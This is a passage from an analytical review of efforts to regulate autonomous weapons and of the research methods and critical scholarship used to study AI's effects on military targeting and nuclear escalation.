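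The ICRC (2026) also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are always military, such as tanks. A bridge or a lorry is a lawful target only while an army uses it or has a sufficient military reason to attack it, and its status can change while a drone is in the air. These restrictions would rule out the Ukrainian quadcopters as their maker described them and any drone trained to look for propane tanks, but not the Phalanx.

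### The case for a treaty and the case against

Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that there was no convincing argument for further restrictions. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but said each state should choose the form that control takes. He also expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages that could reduce harm in war.

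The American delegation praised the elements and said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply. It proposed a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Israel wanted the text to refer only to the laws of war, not to international law more broadly, which might bring in obligations from other fields, such as human rights law. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security conditions.

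China's short statement supported developing rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 China had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them by five characteristics, including that nobody can stop them once they are running and that they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon an army would want to buy has all five, so China could support such a ban without giving up much.

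Austria, which has led much of the diplomacy for a treaty, argued that without common rules a "myriad of national approaches" would weaken the law. This argument applies directly to Russia's position, because if every state may choose its own form of control, one could count a pilot's approval of each shot as human control and another could count a target list loaded a month earlier. The ICRC says users of autonomous weapons may be unable to predict or limit their effects. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office is worried about armed groups and criminals. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

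Existing law already covers these weapons, as opponents of a treaty say, but it does not specify how old a commander's information may be or how large an area one decision may cover. Armed forces can each set their own limits, but soldiers and civilians on the other side then depend on limits chosen by their enemy. A better reason for hesitation is that governments cannot yet say what the right limits are, and a bad one would be hard to change once it was in a treaty. This is more a reason to write general rules with technical annexes that states can revise than a reason to have no treaty.

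### Majorities in New York and consensus in Geneva

States have expressed support for new rules in several ways, so the totals are easy to confuse. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports a joint statement by states ready to negotiate on the draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026) later counted a larger group. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts supporters of binding rules at the review conference in November. The other two figures in the table are votes in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

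| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating on the basis of the draft |
| November 2025 | 156 | A resolution to complete the draft with a view to future negotiations |
| August 2026 | More than 70 | Negotiating on the basis of the draft |
| October 2026 | 163 | A resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

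Five states, including the United States and Russia, voted against the 2025 resolution, and eight abstained. The Anews report with the 2026 total gives only the votes in favour. The resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for talks without promising to accept the result. That probably explains much of the difference between 163 and 98.

In Geneva, any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. The review conference of 16–20 November 2026 ran past 4 a.m. on the 21st. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the AFP report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026). The conference gave the expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

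Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop". States that negotiate normally expect an agreement they can sign, whereas an instrument they develop could be either a protocol or a set of guidelines. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

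The consensus rule also affects a text before anyone formally blocks it. At the United Nations preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental" changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Switzerland and Panama also regretted the losses. States that want more than existing law have to accept cuts or get nothing, while states content with it lose little if the talks fail.

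States can also join a consensus while disagreeing about what they have accepted. Austria regards the elements as the basis for a treaty. Türkiye joined on the understanding that they create no new obligations, that "must" only restates duties a state already has, and that the work should not be a step towards binding rules.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the mine ban because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still influence manufacturers and public opinion, but it would not limit the forces most likely to use such weapons on a large scale. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, but it argued against leaving the CCW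 partly for this reason. Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States have at least accepted the weaker text in Geneva.

### National rules and a supplier's limits

Congress has used its annual defense laws mainly to keep itself informed about autonomous weapons. The law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the law for 2025 requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Both provisions leave the content of the directive to the Pentagon, so a defense secretary could drop the reviews by senior officials and would only have to notify Congress.

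Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is a weaker term than "judgement" or "control". In mid-2026, officials were considering dropping the requirement that a person always choose the target. If ministers drop it, they may not have to change the policy's wording, because an officer who sets the area and the time limit is also involved.

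In February 2026 Anthropic, a private supplier, tried to set a stricter limit by refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government, not to companies.

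The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in either use. He demanded that Anthropic let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes", and said the department would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

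If neither side wanted Claude in autonomous weapons at the time, they were arguing about who should decide later. The Pentagon's strongest point is that voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Amodei's argument about reliability is also strong, but it is a reason for testing, which Directive 3000.09 already requires. It justifies more than that only if one doubts that the Pentagon will follow the directive, and the January order to clear test requirements of "blockers" gives some grounds for doubt. Trump's June memorandum later settled part of the question by barring companies from disabling or altering such systems without approval.

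OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. The contract language it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human *control*. Directive 3000.09 requires human *judgment*, so, read literally, the clause may restrict very little.

Anthropic's limit was narrow too. It covered weapons that attack without a person, so it did not stop Claude from helping the Maven system suggest targets in Iran, with officers giving the final approval.

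### Whether anyone could check

The CCW has no inspectors, and compliance with a rule on human judgement would be among the hardest to verify. A log can record that an officer pressed "approve", but not whether she thought about the decision. A state can also run the same drone with or without an operator by changing a setting, so an inspection reveals little about how the state will use the drone afterwards.

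Access to the software would help, but states are unlikely to grant it. Türkiye stated for the record that the September report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, and other arms producers have the same interest in secrecy. The voluntary exchanges that the United States and India favour might spread good practice between allies, but they would show what governments say they do, and a state that breaks the rules can still describe its official procedure.

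Checking compliance is more realistic after an attack. States could require each weapon to keep a sealed record of who activated it, what area and time limits they set, and what the software identified before it fired. An investigator could then compare those limits with the place and time of the strike. But the weapon and its record may not survive, and any copy may be held by the state under suspicion.

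Some rules would be easier to check than others. An investigator applying a rule that requires "appropriate" judgement would have to reconstruct what a commander knew and thought. The ICRC's proposed rule would limit targets to objects that are always military, so a list of permitted targets in the software could by itself be evidence of a violation. But investigators could read the code in the Russian drones only because nobody had encrypted it, and an army that expected an investigation would probably protect its code better.

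## What each research method can and cannot show

Because of the same secrecy that would hinder treaty inspectors, researchers can rarely examine the software that armed forces use. They also have few events to study. The only nuclear attacks took place in 1945, against a country without nuclear weapons, and few international crises have involved AI. When CSIS presented its wargames, it complained that arguments about AI and escalation had not gone beyond literature reviews, invented scenarios and illustrative games. Researchers have to study substitutes for the events they care about, and each kind of substitute leads to its own typical mistakes.

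### Models and past cases

A formal model starts from assumptions about who the players are and what they want, know and can do. Modellers use these assumptions to derive conditional claims, such as "if both sides can only strike or wait, fear can push them into war". Such a claim can be correct even if the assumptions never hold in practice, but people often mistake it for a forecast. Modellers can also leave out an option that matters. In Robert Powell's work, for example, some crises that look dangerous in simpler models become stable when governments can back down. Models are most useful for checking whether an argument is consistent, and they cannot show how often anything happens.

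Historical comparison uses past cases to make claims about how something came about and under what conditions. Its weak points are the choice of cases and the guesswork about what would have happened otherwise, for instance if Stanislav Petrov had trusted the 1983 missile warning.

Analogies raise a similar problem, because a comparison is informative only if both cases share whatever produced the result. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) compares military AI with other things governments have tried to regulate, including nuclear weapons, landmines, civil aviation and space. One lesson it draws is patience, since American and Soviet diplomats achieved little in the 1950s and it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to bring about a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year. It also points out that states have strong economic reasons to follow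 the rules of civil aviation. An army has no such reason to open its targeting software to outsiders, so the success of aviation rules is weak evidence that similar rules would work for military AI.

### Players, respondents and language models

In a human wargame, organisers give players a scenario and rules and record what they do and why. A single game can show that a path to escalation is possible. If the organisers randomly vary one thing between groups, they can also estimate its effect. CSIS tried to do this by varying what players knew about a rival's AI. The rival's moves were scripted, which kept the groups comparable, but the rival could not react to the players, so the game could not show how a flash war develops as each side reacts to the other. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, and one persuasive player can sway a whole group, so the 29 players provided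 fewer than 29 independent observations.

Survey experiments are relatively cheap. Each respondent reads one of several versions of a short text, and the difference between the groups' answers shows the effect of the changed wording. The results describe stated judgements, and the usual mistake is to treat them as findings about behaviour. Another mistake is to assume that results from one population apply to another. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, automation made a Russian nuclear threat more believable to the British public but not to Members of Parliament.

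Surveying the wrong people can cause a far larger error than surveying too few, and a larger sample does not fix it. A survey of 9,000 adults, the size of Horowitz and Kahn's study of automation bias, can estimate a percentage to within about 1 point. But when Kahn and colleagues compared members of the public with West Point cadets, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice differed by about 10 points.

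Officers have training and procedures, answer to superiors and usually decide in groups. Some of these factors may make them more cautious than the public, and others less. Cadets resemble officers more than the public does, but they are not generals. The public is the right sample for other questions, such as whether voters would punish a government that backed down.

Simulations with language models test how a particular model responds to a particular set of instructions and, usually, a list of options. The findings can be narrow. In Kenneth Payne's games, for example, GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was no deadline and escalated when there was one. The most serious error would be to treat the output as evidence of what human leaders would do.

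### How much the absence of nuclear use proves

Suppose that researchers run ten games and nobody uses nuclear weapons. If the true rate of nuclear use is *r* and the games are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. At a rate of 26 per cent, it would still happen about once in twenty attempts. By the usual 95 per cent standard, ten peaceful games are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 26 per cent. For *n* games, the upper limit is

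1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Games without nuclear use | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Games with real decision-makers are usually near the top of this table. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports three exercises, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The subject was not military, but the numbers suggest how many games researchers can hope to run with people of that rank.

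Comparing two conditions takes even more games. Researchers would need about 200 games in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 10 to 20 per cent.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so rival nuclear powers have existed for 77 years without a nuclear war. By the same formula, this record is compatible with an annual risk of up to 3.8 per cent, or one nuclear war every 26 years on average, if the risk is constant and independent from year to year.

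Researchers can run 300 games overnight with language models, but the extra runs only give a more precise answer about the scenario they wrote. If a model always recommends nuclear use in one of ten plausible crises and never in the other nine, its average rate across the ten is 10 per cent. A team that tests only one of those nine, even 300 times, will report a rate below 1 per cent. Another 3,000 runs would make the team more confident without correcting the error. The extra runs also wouldn't make the scenario more like a real crisis, with tired ministers and contradictory reports.

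In their nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario, not the answer, as the unit of analysis because answers to the same scenario tend to resemble one another. That gives them 76 units on escalation, a respectable number but far smaller than the number of answers. Two specialists wrote all of the scenarios, drawing on published research and data on past crises. Military officers later reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid. The results therefore apply to crises as the two specialists imagine them, which may leave out whatever would be most surprising about a real crisis.

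### Asking experts

Expert elicitation collects specialists' judgements in a structured way, usually on questions with little data. It shows what those specialists believed at the time. The typical error is to treat their judgements as measurements of the world.

The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH carried out a large study of this kind with funding from the German foreign ministry. Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, asked 30 experts in autumn 2021 about twelve emerging technologies, four of which were military uses of AI. Each expert assessed at least five technologies in three steps:

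1. They rated how mature the technology was in the United States, Russia and China in 2021, and how mature it would be in 2030 and 2040.
2. They scored its possible effects from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent"), mostly with separate questions for good and bad effects.
3. They explained their scores in writing if they wished, and could comment on the preliminary results in one of four group discussions.

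The effects concerned arms-race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles (the legal and moral limits on the use of force). Favaro and colleagues defined stability narrowly, as the absence of incentives to build up nuclear forces (arms-race stability) or to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis (crisis stability). They asked 54 questions about each technology and gathered about 8,000 scores. A clustering program then grouped technologies with similar scores.

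The experts expected all twelve technologies to be usable on the battlefield in all three countries by 2040. On average, they thought that AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare would harm all three outcomes. They ranked information warfare among the four worst technologies for crisis stability, together with anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. One reason was that a sustained campaign of false information could divide a leader's advisers over what to believe. They expected the fourth use of AI, in intelligence, communications and command, to slightly strengthen both kinds of nuclear stability but weaken humanitarian principles.

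That exception conflicts with the argument that better tracking of missiles makes a first strike more tempting, perhaps partly because of how the scores were combined. The crisis section had one question about whether a technology could help deliver a disarming first strike. It also included two questions, one about benefits and one about harms, on each of nuclear command systems, the quality of information, time to decide and situational awareness. Suppose a technology scores 5 for enabling a disarming strike, 1 for each of the other four harms and 3 for each of the four benefits. The average harm is 1.8 and the average benefit is 3, so the technology appears to strengthen stability, even though the one high score might matter more than all the others.

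Most questions asked to what extent a technology *could* have an effect, so a score of 4 might mean a small effect that is likely or a large one that is unlikely. The 8,000 scores were also spread over twelve technologies and 48 scored questions, which leaves only about 14 answers per question for each technology.

Favaro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All 30 experts were based in Western Europe or North America, and many of the benefits they saw came from strengthening the United States or its allies. Experts in Beijing might have rated the same effects as harmful. Favaro and colleagues also suspect that choosing 2040 as the end date encouraged the experts to expect everything to be ready by then. They cite research that found earlier forecasts of AI progress were poor, although forecasts of military technology in general were more accurate.

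An expert panel can also score only the technologies its organisers list. The twelve technologies did not include the cheap piloted drones that soon became important in Ukraine.

The British defence and foreign ministries commissioned the study by Black and colleagues in March 2024. The team, from the research institute RAND Europe, had four weeks. It interviewed 54 people from government, international organisations, industry, think tanks and universities, each for up to an hour, and reviewed about 200 of the 1,500 sources on its initial list. It also drew on seven workshops and webinars and two parliamentary inquiries.

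The result was a map of risks and opportunities with ten priority issues. Black and colleagues considered four areas potentially the most serious:

- the manipulation of information, which could also mislead military leaders in a crisis;
- new capabilities for armed groups and other non-state actors, including biological weapons;
- the linked effects of AI on the balance between attack and defence, on escalation and on nuclear deterrence;
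- the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks.

The team graded the ten issues by how much damage they could do but gave no probabilities, because it thought the uncertainty was too great. The list therefore cannot show that any of the ten is likely. Without probabilities, a government also cannot multiply each issue's probability by its expected damage and deal with the largest risks first. The team sensibly suggests looking instead for measures that would work tolerably well in many different futures.

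The team chose its priorities partly by how prominent they were in the interviews and the literature. It also says the debate focuses too much on high-profile subjects such as autonomous weapons and general AI. Selecting by prominence tends to reproduce that bias, and the team's list includes general AI.

The German and British studies are connected, so they should not be counted as two independent confirmations of the same fears. Favaro and colleagues based their questionnaire on a method developed at RAND, and James Black, who led the British study, commented on their scoring criteria. Favaro later spoke at one of the seven events that Black's team used. Black spoke at two of the others and gave evidence to both parliamentary inquiries.

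Expert panels would be more informative if researchers also asked them to forecast near-term events. For example, each expert could estimate the chance that the United States and China will publish a definition of an AI incident by the end of 2027. Researchers could then give more weight to the experts whose estimates proved accurate.

### Reading strategies and budgets

Analysts of doctrine and procurement read strategies, military journals, budgets and contracts, which can show what officers expect and what governments buy. The typical error is to mistake a plan for a capability, as Puranen and Kukkola warn in their study of Russian military writing. Spending is firmer evidence than an article about swarms, because the government must give up something else to pay for it. But a contract for 10,000 drones does not show whether their operators will switch on an autonomous mode. The United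 States may also look more automated than China or Russia simply because it is less secretive about its plans.

### Combining the methods

For each of the three main research questions, some methods could give an informed person good reason to reconsider.

| Research question | Methods that could change an informed person's mind | A result that should do so |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI make a first strike more likely? | Wargames and survey experiments with officers, guided by a formal model | Officers who learn that a rival's AI can track their missiles are no readier to raise the alert level or strike |
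| Does AI upset the balance between conventional forces? | Historical comparison of campaigns, with procurement data | Attackers with more autonomous drones break through more often against similar defences |
| Do people still control the use of force? | Experiments with trained operators, and records of real targeting decisions | Reviewers under realistic time pressure reject most of the wrong targets that researchers have planted |

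The table leaves out expert elicitation and simulations with language models because they are better at suggesting what to test than at testing it. Simulations do, however, provide direct evidence of what advice a particular model would give. Fieldwork, which critical scholars also use, could add to the evidence on human control by showing how often reviewers feel able to refuse a target.

One study could combine several of these methods to answer the first question. It would test the prediction, drawn from Schelling's threshold rule, that people who think a rival can find their missiles will act earlier. The researchers would write 40 crisis scenarios based on historical cases and run each one many times with several language models. They would use the models' choices to find and rewrite scenarios in which a trivial change of wording alters the answer, but would not count those choices as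 results.

About 1,000 officers from several countries would each read about one crisis and recommend a response. Half of them, chosen at random, would also read an intelligence report that the rival's AI is tracking their own side's missile launchers. A sample of the public would answer the same questions, which would show how well the public can stand in for officers.

Finally, the researchers would run wargames between two teams of three, both free to act, and decide at random which games included the intelligence report. Each game would count as one observation. The main outcome would be whether either team put its nuclear forces on alert. Alerts should be far more common than nuclear use, so the study would need fewer games. If tracking raised the share of games with an alert from 30 to 60 per cent, 40 games in each condition would give the researchers about an 80 per cent chance of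 detecting the increase. The 80 games would require 480 players, most of whom would probably have to be retired officers and officials. American, Chinese and Russian experts would predict the results beforehand, so the study would also test the accuracy of their predictions.

The players would still know that no real missiles would be launched. To see how much this matters, the researchers could compare the players' reasons for raising the alert level with the reasons recorded by governments that did so in real crises, such as the United States in 1962 and 1973.

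## What critical research adds

Critical researchers question the concepts, interests and power relations that mainstream security analysts take as given. They also examine how analysts choose which dangers to study. For example, a wargame can show whether officers raise the nuclear alert level more often when they know that a rival's AI is tracking their missiles, but its designers have already decided that war between states is the danger to study.

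Critical researchers mostly ask whom a weapon or policy makes more secure and who becomes less secure as a result, who decides what the problem is, and what current practice leads people to regard as normal. Utrecht University's research project *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare* studies how AI affects civilian harm and the legitimacy, transparency and accountability of military operations. Mainstream analysts may care just as much about civilian harm, but they usually accept an armed force's aims and ask how well a system serves those aims.

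The wider literature on algorithms in war covers strategic stability, ethics, law and norms, and popular images of AI. Watts and Ølgaard (2026), in *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, ask scholars to be more consciously critical and to consider how those images may distort their research. They also want more work on the decision-support systems that armies use in current wars, and less focus on "killer robots".

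In a hypothetical case, software that searches drone video marks a pickup truck outside a farmhouse as an enemy vehicle, with a score of 0.92. An officer studies the image for four minutes and approves an attack. A missile hits the truck and kills the two men in it. A mainstream researcher would ask whether the label was right and whether the officer could have caught a mistake. A critical researcher would also ask how the people who trained the software decided what counts as an enemy vehicle, and how four minutes came to be seen as enough time to review the image.

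### Norms that grow out of use

Diplomats discuss the human role in the use of force as something for a treaty to settle. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argued that armed forces also settle it by using weapons. They define norms as standards of appropriate behaviour. Fundamental norms, such as the protection of civilians, concern what is morally right. Procedural norms concern what works in an organisation, such as acting quickly or obeying the chain of command. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

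1. Armed forces develop, test and use new weapons before states agree on rules for them.
2. In doing so, they adopt routines that they consider efficient.
3. As the routines spread, people come to see them as the proper way to do things.
4. The routines then influence what people take fundamental norms to require, and make stricter rules harder to agree on.

In the case of the truck, the procedural norm might be that one image and four minutes are enough for a check. One overworked headquarters may have started this practice and others may have copied it, but no parliament debated it. If a treaty later requires "appropriate" human judgement, officers could point to the four-minute check as the established standard.

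Bode and Huelss (2017) mention a precedent from the Second World War, when unrestricted submarine warfare weakened a written rule that nobody had repealed. A 1936 protocol generally required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany and the United States ignored this rule, and Britain ignored it in some waters. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on it, partly because the Allies had fought the same way.

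Bode and Huelss acknowledge that practice does not easily become law. Customary law requires widespread practice and a belief that the law demands or permits it, and few states had advanced autonomous weapons when Bode and Huelss wrote. They also describe procedural norms that work against autonomy. Armed forces depend on control, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after investing heavily in them.

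The best evidence for their argument comes from air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, and studies four systems involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. The catalogue draws on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' factsheets, think-tank reports, databases and the press. Where possible, it records how fast each system responds and how many targets it handles at once, as rough indicators of how much a human operator can still do.

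Several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's longer-range S-400 needs 9 to 10 seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts conclude that decades of upgrades have turned operators from active controllers into supervisors. Operators have less to do but must understand a very complex machine well enough to notice when it is wrong.

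The history of the American Patriot system shows how staffing decisions can reduce the human role without any debate about human control. Official figures credited the Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the share below 9 per cent. The US Army nevertheless came to trust the automatic mode so much that it reduced its crews' training and experience. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire at a British Tornado in 2003.

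Bode and Watts infer that states have come to accept an unspoken norm that this reduced role is appropriate. Even opponents of autonomous weapons seem to share it. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Singapore also treated air defence as a special case in the Geneva talks.

A missile that appears over the horizon 15 kilometres from a ship and flies at 900 metres a second arrives in about 17 seconds, and shooting at it usually endangers few civilians. Governments may accept automatic air defence because they have considered these facts, whether or not they have also grown used to it. Bode and Watts cannot rule out this simpler explanation. As they acknowledge, the rules under which crews operate are mostly secret, so a system may have an automatic mode that nobody uses. They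 also chose their four detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often control fails.

Practice can also move toward tighter human control. After the 2003 shootings, Patriot crews needed specific permission from air force controllers to fire. A critical researcher would point out that the dead were British and American airmen, and ask whether the deaths of villagers would have led to the same change. Such deaths may have some effect, since US Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike on the school in Minab.

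Researchers could test the two explanations against each other. If habit matters, states with long experience of automatic air defence should accept weaker rules for other weapons too, such as drones that search for vehicles on land. That experience should not affect their view of such drones if governments judge each risk separately. Many of these states also sell weapons, which the comparison would have to take into account.

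### Hitting a target and choosing one

When militaries call a weapon precise, they usually mean that it hits where it was aimed. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman (2020) argued that such claims confuse whether a weapon hits its target with whether the person or object was a legitimate target.

Suppose a missile hits its target 95 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the chosen targets are legitimate. Then 57 per cent of missiles hit a legitimate target and 38 per cent hit a wrong one. If the missile hits 99 per cent of the time, these figures rise to 59 and 40 per cent, so a more accurate missile is also more likely to kill people who were wrongly targeted. If the army instead keeps the original missile but chooses targets better, so that 90 per cent are legitimate, about 86 per cent of missiles hit a legitimate target.

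Target-recognition software is supposed to improve the choice of targets. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, doubts that it can, because it learns from labels that people assign. For the Pentagon's Project Maven, people labelled 150,000 images by hand in 38 categories, one of which was "ISIS pickup truck". A truck's shape does not show who it belongs to, so a labeller has to infer this from something else, such as armed men nearby, and the software learns to repeat the inference.

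Suppose labellers mark 1,000 trucks as hostile because they see armed men beside them, but 300 of the trucks belong to farmers who carry rifles to protect themselves from thieves. A program that agrees with the labellers about 98 per cent of these trucks will still be wrong about nearly 300. Engineers call the labels "ground truth" and measure accuracy against them, so their test would not reveal the mistake. If the army records the two dead men in the invented case as fighters, the image of their truck may also become a training example and reinforce the error. In *Death by Data*, Fitzgerald (2025) sees a general bias towards action in this process, because analysts take data about the past out of context and use it to act against threats that have not yet appeared.

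Suchman works mainly from official documents and other people's investigations. She draws on Jon Lindsay's account of his time in a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. He described how the unit's targeting work served its preference for raids and reinforced a narrow view of the area. A related pressure, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), is that precision weapons require whole organisations devoted to finding targets.

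The journalist Azmat Khan provides the strongest evidence. She and her team analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from airstrikes between September 2014 and January 2018, and she spent years investigating on the ground. According to Suchman, Khan found death rates far above the official ones and repeated failures to detect civilians or to investigate afterwards. Most of these strikes came before Maven was in wide use, so Khan's findings are evidence about the targeting process to which AI was added and provide little evidence of how AI has changed it.

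Robert Work, who launched Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, gave the best mainstream reply in 2021. He said that misidentification is the biggest cause of unintended attacks and that people misidentify targets all the time. If AI might do better, he argued, there is a "moral imperative" to find out. Suchman calls this magical thinking because the software learns from the same flawed judgements it is meant to correct.

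Work is right that flawed software can still help. A program that labels trucks badly might still flag an outdated record like the one for the school in Minab. Suchman's claim that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" unlawful targeting is therefore too strong. But Work called his idea a hypothesis, and outsiders cannot test it. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* (Issues in Science and Technology), Suchman points out that neither the Pentagon nor allied armed forces publish the details needed to judge whether their systems are valid. She also cites an investigation of predictive policing in which fewer than 1 per cent of predictions matched reported crimes. That comparison is weaker, because predicting a burglary is much harder than recognising a truck.

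In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), the philosopher Neil Renic and the political theorist Elke Schwarz draw on the history of systematic killing to argue that autonomous weapons encourage people to value their targets less and erode the moral agency of those who kill. These effects differ from automation bias, which is a mistake about facts. The officer in the invented case might correctly conclude that the two men are fighters and still never ask whether anyone needs to kill them today, because her screen offers only "approve" and "reject".

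Defenders of such systems answer that close combat damages moral judgement too, since frightened and angry soldiers commit atrocities. Some drone crews have also suffered lasting distress over killing people from thousands of kilometres away, so distance and screens do not always remove moral feeling. Renic and Schwarz's argument is philosophical and historical, but researchers could test part of it by giving officers the same cases on paper and through a targeting interface, then comparing how often they ask about alternatives to killing.

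### The language of strategists

Feminist scholars were asking whom military analysis leaves out long before the current interest in AI. The American researcher Carol Cohn spent about a year among nuclear strategists in the mid-1980s, taking part in their seminars and conversations. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes their language, which was full of "clean bombs", "surgical" strikes and sexual jokes, and in which it was hard to mention victims without sounding naive. As Cohn became fluent in it, she found it harder to express her own concerns. The closest it had to a word for peace was "strategic stability", which referred to numbers and types of weapons.

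She analysed a passage about missiles that carry a single warhead. Suppose each side has 1,000 of them and it takes two to destroy one in its silo. An attacker that fires all of its missiles destroys 500 and has none left, so strategists said the attacker ended up worse off than its victim. This is true if one counts only missiles, but 1,000 nuclear warheads have exploded in the victim's country.

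Her criticism does not refute the theory of crisis stability. A government using Schelling's rule about when to strike first can include citizens' deaths when it values each outcome. But the rule includes only losses that the government cares about, so it may leave out people in a neutral country who die from fallout.

Abstraction also has benefits. Schelling used it to show that a state may become safer by limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack, which is hard to see when one thinks only about the horror of war. Cohn's study is one observer's account of one professional community. It shows convincingly what people there found difficult to say, but it does not show whether a different vocabulary would have changed any decision about weapons.

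### Unequal orders and biased data

In *Nuclear Desire* (2014), Shampa Biswas asks whom the nuclear order protects. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires its other members to renounce nuclear weapons. Biswas argues that this makes the arsenals of a few states look normal and other states' ambitions look like the problem. Meanwhile, people who mine uranium or live near test sites bear much of the harm.

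A similar slant can enter research on AI. The German study of emerging technologies relied entirely on Western experts. In the nuclear benchmark, the language models recommended nuclear options to North Korea more often than to the United States, perhaps partly because they were repeating how English-language texts describe the two countries.

The mainstream reply is that an unfair order can still prevent nuclear war. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while 20 would form 190. But someone can accept Biswas's criticism and still oppose a tenth nuclear-armed state. Her argument strengthens the case for the existing nuclear powers to disarm, which many mainstream arms-control specialists also want.

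Training data can also affect who is protected. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. These were civilian products and have since improved, but a targeting system could likewise make more mistakes about people who rarely appear in its training data.

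People add their own biases, as in the reported Israeli check that a person marked by the Lavender system was male. If one adult in 50 is a fighter and all fighters are men, learning that someone is male raises the probability that he is a fighter from 2 to 4 per cent. Such a check protects most women from mistaken identification but almost no men. Suchman argues more broadly that in counterterrorism, ethnic and behavioural profiling has replaced the uniform as the sign of an enemy.

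Negotiators in Geneva have taken up part of this criticism. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that an earlier version of the draft text on autonomous weapons called on states to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias. The December 2025 version changes this to "prevent and mitigate" and no longer mentions AI models specifically, so that it can cover other software too. Some participants wanted a closer link between algorithmic bias and the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. That link is sound, because software that mistakes one community's traditional dress for a uniform is failing to make that distinction.

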